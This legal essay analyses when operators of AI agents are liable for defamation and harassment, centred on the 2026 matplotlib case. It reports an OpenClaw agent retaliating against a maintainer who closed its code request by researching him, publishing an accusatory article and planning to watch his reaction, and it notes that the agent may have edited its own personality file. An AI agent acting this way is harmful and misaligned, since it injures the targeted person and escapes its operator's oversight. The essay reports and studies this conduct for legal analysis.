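# Negligent entrustment, vicarious liability and the operators of AI agents that defame or harass people

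## AI agents, their operators and the matplotlib case

Operator liability for AI agents concerns when a person who starts an AI agent must pay for the harm it does to others. An agent can, for example, publish an accusation about a named person, or pester that person across several websites, while its operator is doing something else. Few legal rules address this directly, so lawyers look to older rules on keepers of dangerous animals, people who hand a gun or a tool to the wrong person, car owners and employers. Negligent entrustment means carelessly giving a thing to someone who one knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. Vicarious liability means being liable for another person's wrong because of one's relationship to that person, without being at fault oneself.

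An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as accounts, email and code. The model only produces text, which the agent software turns into action. The software sends the model a goal, some standing instructions and a record of events so far, and the model returns text that may include a command, for example to post a comment. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This loop runs until the task ends or someone stops it. Timers can also restart it every few minutes or hours, so nobody has to be present.

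### The operator and the other parties

The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running, configures it and gives it its accounts and tasks. This can take little work. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a reporter tries OpenClaw, a free agent program that spread quickly in early 2026. The set-up consists of a name ("Cy"), a role, a manner ("sharp and efficient"), a choice of language model and a link to two messaging services. An operator with larger plans also decides which accounts the agent may use, how often timers wake it, and whether a human reads its messages before they go out. OpenClaw stores a description of the agent's character in SOUL.md, a text file in ordinary English that the model reads at the start of each session. Both the operator and the agent can rewrite this file at any time.

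Three other parties affect what an agent does. The model developer, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the language model and so influences what it will refuse to write, but does not choose the agent's task or accounts. The developer of the agent software writes the loop and the default settings, including a first version of SOUL.md. The hosting platform, such as the code-sharing site GitHub, runs the website where the agent's words appear. It can suspend an account or take down a page, though often only after someone complains.

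An AI agent cannot be a defendant, since it has no legal personality and owns nothing. American judges have begun to say something similar in other fields. Mike Masnick (2026) reported on the technology-law site Techdirt that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held in August 2026 that a person, not an agentic tool, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking statute. The hard part is working out which person. The ruling interprets only that statute and does not decide who pays for an agent's false accusations, but those cases raise the same difficulty.

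### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer in Denver, is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes enter the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explains that a surge of poor contributions from coding agents had led the project to require that any new code have a human behind it who could show that they understood the change.

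In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. It reported that the change cut the time for one operation by 36 percent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The task was labeled "good first issue". Shambaugh says in a follow-up post, *More Things Have Happened*, that he had written it up as an exercise for beginning programmers and had spent longer on the description than the fix would have taken him. He closed the request because the exercise was for human contributors. The maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they would have had reason to reject the code anyway.

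The agent replied on 11 February. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, lists the steps it took under the heading "Counterattack". The agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and earlier contributions. It found at least seven accepted performance improvements, one of them a gain of 25 percent, compared them with its own request, and accused him of hypocrisy. It then wrote an article, published it on a website hosted by GitHub, and linked to it in a comment under the closed request. The first link had the wrong address, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. It also planned to monitor whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down". An agent's account of its own conduct can be wrong, like any text from a language model, but here the article, the comment and the code request were all public.

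The article was titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story* and ran to about 1,100 words. It named Shambaugh, attributed the rejection to insecurity and accused him of protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says it also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes the comment that linked to the article. The comment ends, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Shambaugh calls the article defamatory, but a court would have to test each element of defamation before agreeing.

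Shambaugh said in WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026) that the article was on the first page of Google results for his name a day later. He also estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had come to its article directly and had not read his reply or the full exchange on GitHub. His estimate is informal and he had an interest in the dispute, but it suggests that some readers believed the accusations. He was both amused and alarmed. He understood agents, recognised this one at once and had time to publish a rebuttal on 12 February. The agent posted an apology but left the original article up and kept submitting code to other projects.

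### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's SOUL.md file. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine isolated from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

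A walled-off machine of this kind protects the operator but not strangers. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is* uses the matplotlib case to argue that an agent is no longer in a sandbox if it can send real emails or post on other people's websites.

The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator told it to set its own timers for checking mentions, finding projects and answering comments, and to blog frequently about the work. The operator gave this reason for the blog: "This way I could just read what it was doing". That is important to the question of supervision because the operator was also using the public blog to monitor the agent, and so would normally see a post only once everybody else could.

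The operator's day-to-day guidance came in replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment or a mention, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack and denied having read the article before it was published. Between these two denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This is probably a slip for "did not", since the sentences before and after it are denials and the rest of the statement describes an operator who left the wording to the agent, but opposing counsel would certainly ask about it in court.

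The operator says that when the agent passed on the hostile reactions to its attack, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". Shambaugh's *Forensics and More Fallout* quotes a GitHub comment in which the agent wrote that the operator had also told it to work things out with maintainers and not to waste tokens (the units of text that models process and that providers charge for) on arguing. The agent also claimed in that comment to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against putting much stock in the comment. In both versions, the correction came after the harm. The agent then kept running until six days after the attack was published, and the operator did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh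 asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then went quiet.

The SOUL.md file contains no order to attack anyone. It opens by telling the agent that it is important and "a scientific programming God!" It then instructs the agent to have strong opinions, to champion free speech and, when it is right, "Don't stand down". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it forbids being "an asshole" and leaking private material, and calls everything else "fair game". Some of this comes from OpenClaw's default file, which already encouraged agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking, and invited them to update the file as they learned who they were. OpenClaw's developer therefore supplied part of the personality that the operator deployed.

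### Who wrote the attack

The only source for all of this is an anonymous person with an obvious interest in appearing careless rather than malicious. Nobody has verified the statement, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified in its entry *Incident 1373*. Shambaugh has set out three explanations and estimated how likely each one is.

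He estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, with no human ordering, reading or approving the article. The GitHub records show activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. The research and the long posts followed each other too quickly for a person working by hand. The posts also read like machine-written prose, whereas the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a distinct style. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not look like the work of a troll. This is good evidence that the agent composed the text, but weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, because a single short message from the operator would have left no trace on GitHub.

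Within the 75 percent, Shambaugh distinguishes two possible histories of the SOUL.md file. The operator may have written the combative lines, as misspellings such as "1st ammendment" suggest. Or the agent may have added them by editing the file itself. Many lines read as if a model wrote them, the agent spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech were added. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two. The difference matters considerably for liability, because an operator who wrote the lines knew what they said, whereas one who never reopened the file has to explain the failure to check it.

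The explanation that the operator directed the attack, or foresaw and approved it, has an estimated probability of 20 percent. In its favour, the operator could send the agent messages throughout the 59 hours, waited six days to speak, stayed anonymous and apologised half-heartedly. The published SOUL.md could also be fabricated. Profit is a possible motive, because someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story going viral, although Shambaugh thinks outsiders were more likely responsible. Willison found the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw agent but noted that it is "trivial" to prompt one to do such things while keeping full control.

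The remaining 5 percent is for the possibility that a human was posing as an agent. No such attack had happened before, and an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook.

Shambaugh considers the agent's degree of autonomy secondary, because easy, untraceable attacks are dangerous either way. But autonomy comes close to deciding who is liable. Someone who writes or orders an attack is liable under ordinary rules, which treat the software as a tool. A civil claimant must usually show that a fact is more likely true than not, so if a jury shared Shambaugh's odds, a claim that a human wrote or ordered the article would fail. The case would then depend on what an operator owes for an agent that acted without being told to. The operator's message logs, if they survive, could change the odds a great deal.

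No lawsuit over the article had become public by early December 2026, though a private demand or settlement would leave little trace. A claimant would first have to find out whom to sue. There is also no body of similar incidents yet to compare with this one. In November, Matias (2026) was still asking on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, and linked to Shambaugh's post.

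### Kinds of liability and four comparisons

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. Defamation and negligence are both torts. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. For example, a bakery's driver may be negligent if he knocks down a cyclist while hurrying through a delivery round.

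Direct liability is liability for one's own wrong. The driver is directly liable for driving carelessly. The bakery may be directly liable too, if its manager knew that the driver drank on the job and still sent the van out. The cyclist then has to prove the manager's carelessness as a separate wrong.

The bakery is vicariously liable even if its manager did everything right, because it employs the driver, who committed a tort while doing its work. The cyclist need not show any failing in how the bakery hired or supervised the driver, but must show that the driver committed a tort.

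Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intent. If a customer bites on a shard of glass in one of the bakery's loaves, most American states allow a claim against the bakery no matter how careful its staff were. The customer must still prove that the glass was there and that it caused the injury.

Rathbun's operator could in principle face any of these kinds of claim, and four older relationships offer models for one. The first is the relationship between an animal and its keeper. The keeper of a dog that has shown itself dangerous can be liable for its next bite without further proof of carelessness. On this model, the operator's liability would depend on what they knew, or had reason to know, about the agent's tendencies before 11 February. That knowledge is much easier to establish for the six days that followed, because of the reports of hostile reactions.

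Negligent entrustment concerns what the operator gave the agent, in this case a GitHub account and a blog. Most users would do no harm with these, so a claimant would have to show that giving them to this agent, with this configuration file, was dangerous and that the operator had reason to know it. There is also some doubt whether an agent can count as an unfit user under the rule or is just another instrument.

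Some American states hold a car's owner liable for the carelessness of anyone who drives it with the owner's permission. The operator gave the agent very broad permission, and one of the operator's standing replies was "respond how you want". If the car is the right comparison, the dispute is over whether permission to post on the operator's accounts covers a post the operator never imagined.

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of employment, meaning acts that belong to the job. An employee seems the most natural comparison for the agent, because the operator gave it a job, with duties and occasional feedback. Rathbun's job was to fix code, blog about the work and answer maintainers without asking first, and the attack was a blog post answering a maintainer. But vicarious liability requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and it is uncertain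 whether software can do so when it cannot be sued and has no state of mind that a court recognises.

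## What a victim of defamation or harassment by an agent must prove

Even if a court treated the operator like a dog's keeper or an employer, Shambaugh would still have to show that the article wronged him in a way the law recognises. The obvious claims are defamation and harassment, which both developed for disputes between people who knew what they were saying.

American defamation law is mostly state law and varies slightly between states. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a case about false statements by Google's chatbots, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) listed five elements. The statement must be defamatory, meaning that it tends to damage a person's reputation. It must be published, meaning communicated to at least one person other than its subject. It must refer to the claimant, the recipient must understand its damaging sense, and the claimant must suffer injury. Claimants must also prove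 fault and, in most cases that touch on public affairs, falsity. An article subtitled "The Scott Shambaugh Story" clearly refers to Shambaugh, but the other elements are harder to prove.

### Fact and opinion

Only a false statement of fact can be defamatory. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, quotes the usual test, which is whether the words "would reasonably appear to state or imply assertions of objective fact". An accusation that begins with "in my opinion" can still meet this test. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to exempt everything framed as opinion, because "I think he is a liar" can imply that the speaker knows of a lie. A harsh conclusion is normally safe if the writer sets out the true facts behind it, since readers can then judge for themselves.

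The best-known phrases in the article are probably opinion under that test. Nobody can prove or disprove that a volunteer maintainer is protecting a "little fiefdom". The agent's comment "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" is nearly as vague. The charge of hypocrisy rests on public GitHub records of the speed improvements the project had accepted from Shambaugh and the one he turned away, so readers can compare them and decide whether the charge is fair. The charge would be legally riskier if the article hid his reason for closing the request, because a true but incomplete account can imply something false.

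The claim that he acted out of insecurity is closer to the line between opinion and fact. A motive is a kind of fact, and an accuser can be wrong about it, but courts usually treat a guess at someone's motive as opinion when readers can see the grounds for it. A sentence reporting that he had told colleagues he feared for his position would be different, because it would describe an event that either happened or did not.

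Shambaugh's strongest basis for a defamation claim is the invented details that, he says, the article presented as fact. He would have to identify each one, prove it false and show that it makes him look worse. A wrong date would not be enough. The agent's claim about the speed of its code, which the maintainers came to doubt, would not count either, because it is not about him.

Much of an article that reads as an attack may therefore be lawful in the United States. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), an essay by German media researchers on the matplotlib case, calls the post defamatory without sorting its sentences in this way. The essay's broader concern is that the agent assembled public records into a story about ego and fear of competition, and that such a story can keep shaping a person's public image even after someone corrects the individual claims. American defamation law provides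 little remedy for a hostile arrangement of true facts.

A defendant might also argue that a language model never states facts because it only predicts likely words. Volokh has heard scholars compare the output to a Ouija board and to Scrabble tiles pulled from a bag. He replies that courts look at the effect on an average lay reader, and that AI companies advertise their programs as largely reliable. In his view, a general warning about errors does not protect a company either, just as a newspaper could not escape liability by printing on its front page that it sometimes gets things wrong. The defense is weaker for an agent with its own blog, where its posts may look like any other article. The German researchers add that text without a visible human author can even seem more objective, because no one with an obvious interest appears to be behind it.

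### Publication and injury

Publication requires only one reader, and anyone could read the agent's article. It is less clear that the operator published it. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American tort law that judges often follow, defines publication in section 577(1) as communication made intentionally or by a negligent act. Someone who carelessly leaves a defamatory letter where others will read it can therefore be a publisher. An operator who gives an agent a public blog and doesn't review its posts before they go up might also meet this definition, if the claimant proves this was careless.

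Injury can be hard to prove. In a comment that Volokh reproduced in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, the tort scholar John Goldberg imagines a job applicant whose prospective employer asks an AI program about them and receives a false accusation. The applicant has a strong claim if they can prove that they were rejected because of the accusation. But someone who hears from a friend that a chatbot produces false statements about them, and does not know who else has seen the statements, will find it hard to win.

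Shambaugh's position is somewhere in between. The article was prominent in searches for his name and seems to have convinced some readers, but his case would be much stronger if he had lost a job or contract. Emotional distress can also count as injury. Applying Tennessee precedents, Adams accepted it as sufficient at the opening stage of *Starbuck*, where the claimant described his fear of an attack on his family. Shambaugh's remark that he was partly amused would not help him show distress.

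### Levels of fault

The fault that a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is and on the subject of the statement. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Alabama sued over errors in a civil-rights advertisement. The Supreme Court held that a public official must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it later extended this rule to public figures. Lawyers call this state of mind "actual malice", though it does not require spite. The claimant must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities.

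In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a magazine had falsely called a lawyer a communist. Because he was a private individual, the Court let states set a lower level of fault, as long as they required some. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes the resulting scheme in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law blog he founded.

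| Claimant and subject | Least fault that can suffice | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure | Knowing or reckless falsehood | Whatever state law allows |
| Private person, matter of public concern | Negligence | Proven injury only, unless the falsehood was knowing or reckless |
| Private person, private matter | Perhaps none, though almost all states require negligence | Presumed and punitive damages possible |

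An operator would try to place Shambaugh in the top row. A person can become a public figure for a limited purpose by stepping into a particular controversy, and the operator could point to the dispute over AI-written code in open-source projects. But applying a project's rule to one small request is hardly a bid for public attention. The interviews and posts that followed should not count either, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot create their own defence by making the claimant a public figure. Shambaugh is probably a private person attacked on a matter of public concern, in which case he would need to prove negligence and actual injury.

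### Whose fault counts when no human read the words

A court cannot examine a language model's state of mind, so the fault must be a human's. Likewise, under the Delaware rule that Adams applied, a claimant who sues an organisation must show that the people responsible for the publication had the guilty state of mind. Adams declined to decide before seeing any evidence who those people are when a chatbot produces the words, but thought they might include Google's legal department. When a hobbyist runs the agent, the only candidate is the operator, but the operator in this case denies having read the article before it appeared.

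An operator who did not read what the agent wrote did not know that anything in it was false. Recklessness is almost as hard to show, because the Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that the defendant must have had serious doubts about the truth, so failing to check is not enough. The nearest precedent for blaming someone who chose not to look is *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which nobody at a newspaper listened to available tapes that might have cleared the man it accused. Those journalists knew what the accusation was, whereas an operator who leaves every reply to the agent avoids reading anything it writes, true or false. A jury might call that wilful blindness, but a court would probably want some sign that the operator knew this agent made things up about people. A public figure defamed by an agent would therefore have little chance against an inattentive operator,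 at least for the first publication.

Volokh looks for fault later, after the victim has notified the company. A company will seldom know at the design stage that its program will defame a particular person, but the victim can tell it. If the company then does nothing reasonable to stop the program from repeating the falsehood, it is acting with knowledge, and even a public figure can sue. Volokh sketches a filter that checks each answer against a table of known false assertions before the user sees it, though he concedes that it would block some harmless sentences and miss some reworded libels.

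This duty would be much easier for an operator to meet than for a chatbot company, because an agent's article is a single page that the operator can delete. But Volokh's approach does not address harm done before the complaint, and an article can do most of its harm in those first hours or days.

For that earlier period, Volokh uses a negligence theory modeled on defective product design. The claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An operator's alternatives might include a standing instruction not to write about named individuals, or a requirement that a human read and approve each message before it goes out.

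Volokh has doubts about this kind of liability. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy), he warns that juries are poor judges of competing experts, and that the cost of litigation could make companies limit what their programs write about real people. He also observes that an AI company may be unable to take the extra care over each of its program's answers that a reporter can take over one story. That last concern does not apply to someone who runs a single agent, since one person can read a handful of blog posts.

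In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, instead of looking for a guilty mind. Where the law would require proof that a human acted knowingly or recklessly, they would require the people who design, maintain and deploy the program to act reasonably. They argue that the Supreme Court chose a subjective standard to keep people from censoring themselves, and that this concern does not apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

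Ayres and Balkin would apply a standard of reasonable care to defamation whether a person or an AI agent writes the prompt. A person who prompts a model and publishes the result must take reasonable care in both steps, and should know that a model asked for damaging material may invent it. If another AI agent writes the prompt, they would apply a test borrowed from product liability. The matplotlib article has features of both situations, because the operator wrote or at least supplied the general instructions, while the agent software generated the request that led to the article.

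A negligence standard would be close to existing law for private claimants, since *Gertz* already permits liability for negligence, but it would be a large change for public figures. The person who pays the damages is human and can certainly be deterred from speaking, and Volokh argues that people have a First Amendment right to use AI programs as tools for their own speech, as they do with cameras. Ayres and Balkin have the stronger argument when an operator had nothing to say and never saw the words, but liability for such words could still discourage people from running agents that publish accurate criticism.

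The Supreme Court has not decided whether *Sullivan* applies to text composed by an AI. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Barrett asked whether a human who leaves content moderation to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice, but she did not answer. Until the Court decides, judges must apply *Sullivan* to claims by public figures, whether a person or an AI composed the text.

The German researchers describe the disagreement as one between content responsibility, which attaches to a particular harmful statement, and system responsibility, which attaches to creating or running a system that can produce such statements. They think system responsibility may be the better fit where no human decided what the agent would say. American courts could accept part of this without new legislation, by looking for negligence in how the operator set up and supervised the agent. They could not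 accept all of it, because an agent that publishes only true statements and opinions has defamed nobody, even if its operator was careless.

### Lawsuits against chatbot developers

The best-known decisions so far concern developers whose chatbots or search summaries gave false answers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it wrongly said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out these grounds and quotes the order.

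The court first held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen repeated warnings, knew that the program sometimes made things up, and confirmed within 90 minutes that it had done so here. Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and the court rejected his argument that releasing a program known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Finally, he admitted that he had suffered no damage.

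An operator in the matplotlib case could not rely on most of this. The agent published its article publicly, some readers believed it, and nobody has described precautions comparable to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, which its expert called industry-leading. But the part about negligence means that claimants would still need evidence of what a careful operator does, not just evidence that agents sometimes write falsehoods. No settled practice exists yet for hobbyists who run agents.

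In July 2026 Adams allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed against Google over 22 statements, including false accusations of sexual assault. The ruling decides only that his complaint is sufficient to go forward. Adams distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had a full record of the warnings and the reader's reaction, and noted that Delaware does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Starbuck had also sent Google's legal department two written notices before any of the 22 statements appeared. Consistent with Volokh's theory of notice, Adams wrote that it was at least possible that the responsible people knew of the problem and did nothing.

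Adams also gave provisional weight to what the chatbot had said about itself, including that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about Starbuck. A claimant against an operator might likewise cite an agent's own account of its campaign in the first stage of a lawsuit. At trial, that account would need support from logs or witnesses.

Other disputes have produced less guidance. 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of five of them, reports that Starbuck settled his earlier suit against Meta in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum and agreed to advise the company on political bias and invented answers. The Australian mayor Brian Hood, whom ChatGPT had wrongly described as a convicted criminal, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 but never did. The survey found no report of an appeal in *Walters* by mid-November 2026. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google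 over an AI summary that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported in January that a federal judge had found Google's attempt to move the case out of state court too late, a ruling that did not address the defamation claim.

A German court has gone further in an interim order of 28 May 2026. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the order forbids Google to repeat false claims about two publishers and treats the company as directly responsible for its summaries. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that the judges did not consider a warning to check the answers sufficient and that Google announced an appeal. The judges reasoned in part that only Google could correct the system. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions or switch it off but cannot retrain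 the model, so the same reasoning could support holding both the operator and the developer responsible.

*When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) covers a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case that tests how the law treats AI-generated content. This case may be closer to an operator's position.

### Leaving a known post online

An operator who did not knowingly publish an article can still become responsible for leaving it up. Section 577(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers defamatory material on land or movable property that a person possesses or controls. A person who knows the material is there and intentionally and unreasonably fails to remove it is liable for its continued publication.

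The standard example is *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), one of several cases that Volokh cites. Someone had written a sexual slur about a woman on the wall of a tavern's men's room. Her husband telephoned to demand its removal. The bartender said he would get to it when he had time, but the words were still there later that evening. A California appeals court held that a jury could find the tavern's owners liable. An Ohio court took a different view in *Scott v. Hull* (1970), refusing to hold a building's owners liable for graffiti on an outside wall.

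The rule fits the days after the attack better than the attack itself. By then the operator knew of hostile reactions and presumably could have deleted the article. But a court would have to accept that a hosted web page is like a wall, and Shambaugh would need proof that the operator knew of the article and not just of complaints. Under *Gertz*, he would also have to show that the operator was at least careless about whether the article's claims were true. A direct message identifying the false sentences would supply most of the missing proof, and victims would be wise to send one quickly if they can find out where to send it.

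### The English approach to publication

A claimant in England has an easier task on fault and truth, because liability does not ordinarily depend on carelessness and the defendant has to prove that the statement was true. But section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks that Walters would have struggled with this requirement too, because only one person saw the statement and he did not believe it. An article near the top of a person's search results is far more likely to meet the requirement.

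The hard issue in England is who counts as the publisher. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, issued it in July 2026. The statement does not bind the courts, but judges are likely to consult it.

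Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that, under the final text, a person is a publisher if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. The answer depends heavily on the facts, but a person is more likely to be a publisher if they review the output by hand before it appears, or deliberately use the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. The final text drops an earlier draft's attempt to fit AI into the existing division between people who create a defamatory statement and people who merely pass it on.

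Neither circumstance clearly describes the matplotlib operator. They say they did not review the article, and the project was an experiment with no known business behind it. But they told the agent to blog frequently and to answer people without asking first, which looks much like authorising publication in general, if not this particular post. A claimant would argue that authority to publish whatever the agent writes includes authority to publish its mistakes. The operator would answer that a person can only authorise a statement if they know its gist. An English judge could accept either argument under the test.

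Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, report that under this test even the developer of the underlying model could become a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. They add that the statutory defences are uncertain. The defence for website operators, for example, assumes that a statement has a "poster" whom the operator can contact, which makes little sense if the poster is a program. Commenting on the draft in *UKJT consultation*, CMS considers the defences of honest opinion and public interest unlikely to be available where no legal person reviewed the output. An operator who does not review an agent's output could therefore lose the honest opinion defence, which best fits phrases such as "little fiefdom".

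### Harassment, intent and repetition

A harassment claim can succeed even if the statements are true, since accurate statements can also be used to torment someone. Most American states recognise the tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally or recklessly caused severe distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. Insults and unkindness do not meet this standard, and a single hostile blog post seldom would.

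Tort law treats people as intending a result when they want it and also, as Ayres and Balkin note, when they know it is substantially certain to follow. Recklessness requires deliberate disregard of a high probability of distress. The matplotlib operator wanted an agent that fixed bugs. The agent's combative personality file made friction likely, but expecting friction is very different from knowing that a particular volunteer would suffer severe distress.

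The agent's own text looks much worse, with its "Counterattack" heading and plan to watch for Shambaugh's reaction. These would be powerful evidence of purpose in a human's diary, but software produced the plan, and the only human involved denies having known of it. A court could connect the plan to that person if it adopted Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends its foreseeable consequences, but no established rule of this tort currently makes that connection.

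Under England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997, a victim need not prove that the defendant intended harassment, but must prove a course of conduct that amounts to it. For a single victim, this means conduct on at least two occasions. The conduct must go beyond the ordinary annoyances of life, and the defendant must have known, or ought to have known, that it amounted to harassment. A defendant ought to have known if a reasonable person with the same information would have thought so. A victim can obtain an injunction and damages, including for anxiety.

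Repetition is hard to count when an agent acts. A court might treat MJ Rathbun's article, the comment it posted twice and its later write-up as several occasions or as one. If only the operator's own acts count, there may be one relevant act, the set-up, which took place before the agent had picked anyone to attack. If every post counts as the operator's conduct, one careless instruction to an agent on a timer could produce a hundred occasions overnight. The Act attributes one person's conduct to another who helped or procured it, but that provision is written for conduct carried out by a person.

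In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), a former customer kept receiving automated bills and threats of legal action for money she did not owe. British Gas argued that she should have taken them less seriously because a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and refused to dismiss her claim, pointing out that people program the computer and put the material into it. She had also complained to British Gas repeatedly. An operator who lets an agent keep contacting someone after a complaint would be in a similar position. Before any complaint, the Act's reference to "the same information" favours operators who know little about what their agents are doing.

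### Rules for physical injury and the First Amendment

The older comparisons could fill some of these gaps by treating the operator's carelessness as the wrong. But the rules on entrusted instruments, dangerous animals and borrowed vehicles developed mainly in cases of physical injury and property damage. The Restatement's section on handing a thing to an unfit user refers to physical harm, as does the general duty of reasonable care in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which Ayres and Balkin quote. Courts have been more cautious about imposing liability for carelessness that harms only feelings or reputation, partly because words can reach an unlimited number of people. An employer's vicarious liability is not limited to physical harm, and newspapers have long been liable for libels by their reporters.

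A judge could extend the physical-injury rules by analogy, but the First Amendment would still apply. The leading case is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken incest with his mother. A jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the parody as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure who sues over such a publication for emotional distress must still prove that it contained a false statement of fact, and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

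In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court protected hateful picketing near a soldier's funeral because the signs addressed matters of public concern, even though the father who sued was a private person. Lower courts have also been wary of negligence claims over the content of speech. Volokh mentions a Ninth Circuit decision that rejected such a claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia, even though its alleged errors had led readers to eat poisonous mushrooms.

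A claim that the operator negligently entrusted a blog to a dangerous agent would still have to meet the requirements of defamation law, because the blog did harm only through what the article said. A public figure would still have to prove knowing or reckless falsehood, and nobody could recover for the phrase "little fiefdom" by proving that the operator was careless in giving the agent access to the blog.

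*Gertz* allows private claimants to recover for negligence if they prove a false statement of fact and actual injury. If Shambaugh proved all of that, calling the claim negligent entrustment would not evade any constitutional requirement. The comparison would only explain what the operator's negligence consisted of. A court could ask whether the operator had reason to know that the agent was likely to attack people, much as it would ask whether a car owner had reason to know of a borrower's record of drunk driving, and still require every other element of defamation.

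Volokh notes a further objection, that negligence liability might be appropriate for death or bodily injury but too costly for injury to reputation. He finds the question difficult, and also quotes Justice White's observation that other businesses must pay for the damage they cause. The cost objection is serious for AI companies that answer millions of questions about people they have never heard of, but weaker for an operator who chose to let one agent publish.

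The reply is even stronger for harassment that harms through volume. An agent that sends someone 500 emails in a night makes the inbox unusable, whatever their content. Liability for failing to stop the agent would not depend on the message, so *Falwell* would be much less of an obstacle.

### When Section 230 might protect an operator

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. It is the main reason GitHub would be hard to sue over the article. An operator is also a user of online services and might argue that the words came from the agent or from the company that trained the model.

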